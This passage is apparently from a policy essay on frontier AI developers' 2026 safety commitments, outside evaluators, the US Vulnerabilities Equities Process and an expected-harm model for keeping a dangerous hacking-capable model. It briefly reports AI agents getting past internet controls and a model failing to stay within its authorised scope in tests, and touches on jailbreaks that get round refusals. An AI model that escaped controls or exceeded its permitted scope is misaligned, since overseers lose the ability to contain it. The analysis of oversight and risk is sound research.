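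The declaration also didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. At this threshold, the company promises security projects, closer logging of its own AI development and more outside review. It promises to delay a model only in situations that depend on what its rivals are doing.

### Promises that depend on rivals

If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that it alone will soon have a model past the research threshold, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it also promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

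OpenAI's clause lets it relax its requirements if another laboratory releases a dangerous system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Suppose one company already rents an unguarded hacking model to anybody who pays. If a second company keeps tight limits on an equally good model, it inconveniences defenders but barely hinders criminals, who can go to the first company. The best case for such clauses is therefore the same replaceability argument as before, and it holds only if the second company's model adds nothing to what criminals can already get.

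The objection is that every developer can weaken its safeguards in turn without breaking a promise to stay above the offender. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10. Three careful companies are at 9 when a fourth releases a dangerous model at 4. One of the careful companies drops to 6, which is still above the offender. The other two now have two rivals with weaker safeguards, and can drop to 5 or 6 while keeping the promise. If somebody later releases a model at 2, they can all drop again. The least careful company ends up setting everyone's standard, which is the outcome Anthropic said it feared if it paused alone.

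Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its situations applies. Its promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about rivals, so it can carry on whenever the evidence is poor. It could instead have promised to delay unless it had strong evidence that a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Anthropic had earlier promised to slow down if all its competitors did too. In June, Tech Trenches objected that at least one competitor would always refuse, which would release Anthropic from that promise.

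Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to quietly use its rivals as an excuse. If it relies heavily on the argument that others already impose similar risks, the decision must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the directors. The company must also report what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

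### Pauses and shelved releases

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming model, Astra. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised stronger monitoring and containment, citing Astra and the attack on Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

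OpenAI resumed the run on 28 August. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking. Two days later it began releasing the model, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

Under its framework, OpenAI should halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It stopped some work and tightened its controls, so the framework seems to have influenced it. But OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient, less than four weeks after raising the alarm. It had also discovered Astra's ability late, and may have been developing a Critical model for some time without the safeguards required at that level. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models come too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose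 much earlier in development.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The rewrite might make the rules more precise or easier to meet, and OpenAI will make that choice already knowing what its models can do.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after another agent got past its internet controls. According to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back a new flagship model is expensive, and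 no rival had forced OpenAI to do it.

Anthropic halted outside hacking tests in August and paused some riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted better security and alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

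Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, before it declared the research threshold met, and it released Mythos 5.2 on schedule. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

The costliest restraint of 2026 was largely voluntary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had listed the dropped pledge among his criticisms. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological requests aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these cost Anthropic a great deal. They are good evidence that it will sometimes put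 safety ahead of revenue, but weaker evidence of what it will do next year, when it has public shareholders and no rule that obliges it to make the same choice.

### Outside evaluators

In September Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for his company. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord provides for internal controls, a board committee and outside auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

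Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware and office space and use much the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has less access and needs approval to publish.

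METR's November work on automated research, which began before this arrangement, shows both what evaluators can add and the limits they face. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would help rivals speed up too. That fear is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR on some points instead of Anthropic.

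OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to send a team of six for four months and publish two reports, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

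In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. He seems right, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary access. By early December, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had partly kept its own.

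Both companies choose their evaluators, and neither has given them the power to stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### What outsiders can verify

Anyone with an account can test whether a public model refuses a hacking request, but they cannot rule out that some trick would get round the refusal. Anyone can also check whether Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, as it promises, and see what it changed in each version of its policy.

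Anthropic planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is harder to confirm than some other kept promises because Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

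Outsiders find it hardest to verify what happens inside a developer's laboratory, including how well it guards its models against theft. Anthropic now also promises to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research is exempt. METR's team could check far more of this than the public can, if it has time to look and permission to publish.

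### Giving a capability up

A developer that pauses training or shelves a release still holds the model, so a thief could still copy it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have promised to delete a model because of what it can do. Anthropic's policy provides for delays, security and reports, but not for deletion. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company instead promised to keep the parameters of its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as it exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Those may be good reasons to keep an ordinary chatbot, but a company that holds hacking models for defence would need to exempt them from such a promise.

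A useful trigger for deletion would be an event that outsiders can recognise. When a developer replaces a restricted hacking model with a better one, defenders no longer need the old model, but a thief could still use it. The developer could promise to delete the old model within a month of the replacement. It could also promise to delete a model if hired testers stole a copy and the company couldn't fix the security weakness by a set date.

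Deleting a model prevents the most harm while nobody else has its capability. It would be a mistake to wait until rivals catch up, because deleting one copy would then remove little danger. But defenders also gain most from the capability before rivals have it, so the developer will always have a plausible reason to keep its best model a little longer. It should therefore settle the conditions for deletion before training begins, and let somebody else judge whether they apply.

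## How to weigh the harm risked against the harm prevented

Whoever decides whether a developer should keep or delete a model has to compare the harm it might do with the harm it might prevent. The US government has had a procedure for a similar comparison since 2010. When one of its agencies finds a zero-day vulnerability, officials decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret so that spies or police can use it to break into computers.

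### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Officials call this procedure the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP, where "equities" means the interests at stake. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains how it works. The agency that finds a flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to say how either choice would affect them. If they can't agree, a review board votes. Its members come from the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State, among others.

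If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board votes to withhold it, the board reconsiders every year, or within a business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

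The government's 2017 charter for the process groups the factors under four headings. Defensive factors include how widely people use the product, how likely others are to discover the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and whether a patch would reach users. Operational factors include how useful the flaw is to intelligence agencies and police, and whether they have another way to get what they want. The other two headings cover relations with industry and with other countries. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

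These are sensible questions, but the board has no good way to turn the answers into a decision. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. Even Microsoft finds it hard to learn how many medical devices and banking machines contain a vulnerable piece of its code.

Outsiders can't check the results either. The government used to say that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* counts 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023, ten of which officials had considered in earlier years. It doesn't give the number kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate the percentage. It also reports that the number of disclosed flaws that makers later patched "is unknown", because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. Flaws that an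 agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement don't go through the review.

For a doctoral dissertation, *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question*, Polley (2022) interviewed people familiar with the process. They indicated that officials' views on disclosure depend partly on which agency they work for, and that the intelligence agencies' majority on the board may affect its decisions. Polley concluded that consumers and industry are underrepresented. She also found that nobody can enforce the charter, and recommended that it define an "overriding interest". Canada has dealt with part of this problem. According to CSE, its signals intelligence agency, the Canadian review board has two chairs, one from the defensive side of the agency and one from the side that gathers intelligence.

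Other critics think the process gives too much weight to defence. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait argued that it inherently harms American intelligence operations. A reply in Just Security pointed out that the government created the process to consider more than intelligence, because secret flaws endanger everyone who uses the software.

AI has made it riskier to keep a flaw secret. The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In November, Anthropic cut the time it gives makers to fix serious flaws from 90 days to 30, partly because it was seeing more rediscoveries, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. A board that waits a year to reconsider a flaw now seems far too slow.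 Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change because AI is finding so many flaws.

An AI developer's choice differs from the board's. An agency keeps a flaw to attack and protects the public by disclosing it, whereas a developer claims to protect the public by keeping its model. The developer must also consider thousands of flaws at once, including many its model hasn't found yet. But the board's questions about rediscovery and patching still apply. As a Lawfare contributor observed about the VEP, disclosing a flaw does net harm if nobody deploys a patch.

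### A simple comparison

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, gave an everyday example in AFP's *Tech debt coming due* (2026). A company can install a patch immediately, with perhaps a 1% chance of breaking something, or test it first and risk an attack that could cost $50 million. Suppose a breakage would cost $1 million and the delay carries a 0.1% chance of the attack. The expected loss is $10,000 if the company patches immediately and $50,000 if it tests first.

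We can compare holding a dangerous model with abstaining in the same way. Holding does better when

**f × B > q × C + a + s × h**

- B is the harm expected if the capability spreads while defenders are unprepared.
- f is the share of B that holding averts.
- C is the harm if the holder loses control of the model, for example to a thief.
- q is the probability of losing control.
- a is the expected harm from accidents, such as a test that gets into a stranger's network.
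- s is the number of months by which holding hastens the spread of the capability.
- h is the harm done by each of those months.

The values in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. One unit of harm is the damage from closing a regional hospital for a week. If B is 100, f is 0.12, q is 0.05, C is 80, a is 2, s is 2 and h is 3, holding the capability averts 0.12 × 100 = 12 units of harm. It risks 0.05 × 80 = 4 units from loss of control, 2 from accidents and 2 × 3 = 6 from hastening the spread. These risks also total 12 units, so holding the capability and not holding it are equally good.

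Changing one value at a time shows how easily the answer moves.

| Value changed | Harm averted | Harm risked | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| f falls to 0.06 | 6 | 12 | Abstaining, by 6 |
| f rises to 0.24 | 24 | 12 | Holding, by 12 |
| q falls to 0.01 | 12 | 8.8 | Holding, by 3.2 |
| q rises to 0.10 | 12 | 16 | Abstaining, by 4 |
| s falls to 0 | 12 | 6 | Holding, by 6 |
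| s rises to 4 | 12 | 18 | Abstaining, by 6 |

With these values, speeding up the spread by one month does as much expected harm as raising the chance of losing control by 3.75 percentage points. A developer with excellent security could therefore still do more harm than good if its announcement made its rivals work faster.

The answer also depends on when the developer asks, so it can be right to keep a model that it would have been wrong to build. Once rivals know that a method works, deleting the model won't slow them down, so the 6 units for hastening the spread no longer count. If the developer hasn't yet repaired anything, the same values then favour keeping the model by 12 to 6.

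Repairs already installed don't count either, because users keep them even if the developer deletes the model. If the risks of theft and accidents build up evenly over ten months, each month adds 0.4 units from loss of control and 0.2 from accidents. The developer should delete the model once another month of searching would avert less than 0.6 units, or 0.6% of B.

### Why the share of flaws fixed is not f

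By November 2026, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The example also uses 12% for f, but this is a coincidence, because f is a share of all the harm that attackers would otherwise do, not of reported flaws.

Suppose that 60% of that harm would come through software flaws and the rest through stolen passwords and deception. Suppose also that the holder finds half of the flaws in time, maintainers fix 80% of those, and users install half of the fixes before attackers strike, with each flaw weighted by the harm it would cause. Then f is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. It would rise only to 0.15 if maintainers fixed every flaw the holder found, but to 0.24 if users instead installed every fix in time.

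The share of flaws fixed is even less informative when every flaw counts equally. Google's threat researchers found that attackers had exploited only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). A defender could therefore fix 430 of every 431 flaws and prevent no attacks.

Discovering a flaw can also help attackers. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and attackers were using it within four days of its publication. They might have found the flaw later anyway, but if publication brought their attacks forward, the extra harm reduces f.

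Installation takes the longest. A study by the security firm Tuskira, described in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), estimated that three to five months pass between a private report and an installed fix at a large organisation. A flaw in ImageMagick, a program for editing images, can spread to 18 or more other software packages, and each needs its own update. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the US government has created a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to check AI-found flaws, remove duplicates and distribute patches. If it works, it could raise f without anyone having to hold a more dangerous model.

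A developer should also exclude from the harm prevented whatever safer tools would have prevented. If publicly available models could have prevented 8 of the 12 units, the restricted model prevents only 4, and holding it is no longer close to being worth the risk.

### Release with safeguards

Besides restricting a model or abstaining, a developer can offer it to the public with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. The comparison then also has to include the harm people could do by getting round the safeguards.

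Suppose a public release raises f from 0.12 to 0.18, because clinics and volunteer programmers can now search their own code. The release then averts 18 units of harm, while the other risks, if unchanged, still come to 12. Suppose also that criminals who defeated the safeguards would do 40 units of harm. If the chance of that is 10%, release adds 4 units of risk and is 2 units better than restricted access. If the chance is 20%, it adds 8 and is 2 units worse. The two options are equal at 15%.

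The harm from a failed safeguard could be large because exploits have become cheap. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* estimates that using Mythos Preview to produce an exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in Firefox or Windows costs about $2,000.

It may be hard to get the extra protection without the extra misuse. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah note in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that restricting access reduces unauthorised use but can also limit defensive uses. Safeguards that block every request to find or exploit a flaw create the same problem. Criminals gain little, but defenders can't use the ability either, so f doesn't rise. Release does better than restricted access only if the safeguards can distinguish the clinic's engineer from the criminal fairly well.

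### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

C is 80 in the example because a thief would gain something criminals didn't already have. If criminals already had an equally good model, the theft would add little risk, so C depends on the baseline the developer chooses.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines against which a new model can be compared. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline also includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly contrasts a fixed historical standard with the risk a model adds to what already exists.

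The post-AI baseline fits a single developer's decision, because the developer can change only what its own model adds. It causes problems when every developer uses it, because each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each increase risk by 1% in a month, for a 10% increase overall. If that continued and compounded, total risk would more than triple in a year, though no company added more than 1% in any month.

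*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that weakening safeguards to match a rival's can increase total risk, even when a company believes it won't. Accidents, for instance, are likely to increase as more people use a model. The report also warns that standards could erode in steps too small to notice.

A developer should use the same baseline for benefits and risks. Suppose criminals can already get a nearly equal model. C falls from 80 to 10 and holding no longer hastens the spread, so the harm risked is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 units. But defenders have also lost nearly all of their head start, so f might fall from 0.12 to 0.02, and holding would avert only 2 units. Abstaining is now slightly better. A developer that updated the risks but kept the old benefit would compare 12 units averted with 2.5 risked and wrongly conclude that holding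 was clearly better.

A regulator has more reason to use a fixed baseline, because it is responsible for the danger from the whole industry. It could limit the total danger and require any developer that wanted to add to it to show that the total would stay within the limit.

### Who bears the harm, and who caused it

Corsi and colleagues treat society as a whole as the party that AI affects. That makes sense for estimating a total, but it leaves out how protection and risk are divided. Suppose the customers of partner organisations get 10 of the 12 units of protection and bear 3 of the 12 units of risk, while outsiders get 2 and bear 9. Total protection equals total risk, but the partners' customers gain 7 units and the outsiders lose 7. A contractualist would object to this division even if holding the capability prevented more harm overall than it risked.

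The outsiders are likely to include what *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls "trailing-edge organizations", such as a clinic that runs old software and installs updates late. A developer should therefore weigh the harm risked against the harm prevented for everybody, and then again for outsiders alone. If outsiders are exposed to more harm than they are spared, the developer can pay to repair their systems until the harm prevented is at least as great as the harm risked.

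The sum also gives equal weight to harm the developer causes and harm it fails to prevent. Someone who thinks causing harm is twice as bad would double the right-hand side to 24, and f would have to reach 0.24 for holding to break even. But someone who blames thieves and rivals for their own acts would double only the 2 units for accidents, which raises the right-hand side to 14 and the break-even value of f to 0.14. These two people could agree on every probability in the example and still disagree about how large f must be.

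### Estimates from an interested party

A developer that wants to keep its model can get the answer it wants without lying. Suppose it estimates f at 0.15, q at 0.03, a at 1.5 and s at one month. Each value is a little more favourable than the one in the example, and an outsider would struggle to refute any of them. Together they give 15 units of harm averted and 6.9 risked, so the tie in the example becomes a margin of more than two to one in favour of keeping the model. A determined critic could adjust the same values in the other direction.

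Polley's interviews suggest that officials have this problem too, even though they don't sell the flaws they vote on. Comparing AI companies' own assessments won't solve it, because their safety frameworks define levels of risk differently and require tests at different intervals (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the companies' risk assessments fall short of what people expect in mature safety fields. MIRI is a research institute that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, but the standard it appeals to is fair.

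An independent test can be more useful than further argument about the estimates. Suppose the developer thinks q is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, which averages 5%, and outsiders hired to try to steal the model could find out which. At 1%, holding the model is better than abstaining by 3.2 units. At 9%, the harm risked is 15.2 units and the developer should abstain. Knowing q in advance is worth half of 3.2, or 1.6 units, because the developer can then hold the model only if q is 1%. It should run the test first unless the losses from the delay and the test itself would exceed that.

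### Catastrophes without a known probability

No test of this kind can establish the chance of a disaster far worse than any on record. Suppose losing control of a model could, in the worst case, do 10,000 units of harm. If the chance is one in 100,000, the risk adds 0.1 units to the right-hand side, which hardly matters. If it is one in 100, the risk adds 100 units, and no value of f in the table comes close to offsetting it. We can't tell from the quiet months since April 2026 which estimate is closer.

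Philosophers and economists call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people don't know the probabilities and may not know all the possible outcomes. An average of the two estimates above would look precise but would mostly reflect the judgment of whoever chose them.

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, many governments adopted a precautionary principle for such cases, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the principle suggests acting to prevent the danger before anyone can prove how likely it is.

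Under a stricter version, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the original example, abstaining leads to 100 units of harm. If the developer holds the model and it is stolen, 88 of those units remain, the theft adds 80, and accidents and the faster spread add 8, for a total of 176. The rule therefore favours abstaining, even if the chance of theft is one in a million. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who followed such a rule could never cross a street.

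The rule doesn't always favour abstaining, though. Suppose attackers with the new capability could do 300 units of harm to an unprepared world but only 200 after repairs. The worst outcome of holding is now 200 + 80 + 8, or 288, and the rule favours holding. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that strong precaution gives no guidance when every option carries serious risks, because it forbids both action and inaction.

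Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) offers a more limited version, which applies the worst-case rule only when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. A model that finds software flaws doesn't clearly meet the second condition, because abstaining leaves hospitals open to attack and their patients care a great deal about the protection they would lose. A model that could design a pathogen comes much closer to meeting it, because abstaining leaves people roughly as safe as they are now and holding the model would offer little protection in time.

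### Expected value, proportionality and precaution compared

Someone who goes by expected value would hold the model if the harm prevented were even slightly greater than the harm risked. Proportionality normally requires a larger margin, because the developer is putting at risk people who have done nothing to deserve it, but there is no accepted rule for how large. The laws of war forbid harm to civilians that is "excessive" in relation to the military advantage, and they give no ratio. For illustration, suppose the harm prevented must be at least twice the harm risked.

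Proportionality also restricts what counts as a benefit. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), Thomas Hurka argues that a war's economic benefits can't help to justify it, though harms of every kind count against it. Similarly, suppose a capability is expected to prevent 12 units of harm and risks causing 12, while access fees and better coding tools are worth 5 units to the developer and its customers. Someone calculating total expected value could add those 5 units to the benefits, making them 17, but someone judging proportionality would leave them out.

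The table applies the three approaches to the values from the earlier example, leaving out the 5 units of commercial benefit. For precaution, it uses the strict worst-case rule.

| Values | Averted | Risked | Expected value | Proportionality, at two to one | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 12 | 12 | Either | Abstain | Abstain |
| f = 0.24 | 24 | 12 | Hold | Hold | Abstain |
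| q = 0.01 | 12 | 8.8 | Hold | Abstain | Abstain |
| s = 4 | 12 | 18 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

A developer could meet the two-to-one standard without claiming a larger f. If it cut the chance of losing control from 5% to 1% and hastened the spread by one month instead of two, the harm risked would fall to 5.8 units (0.8 + 2 + 3), less than half of 12. The developer has far more control over its own locks and announcements than over whether a clinic installs a patch.
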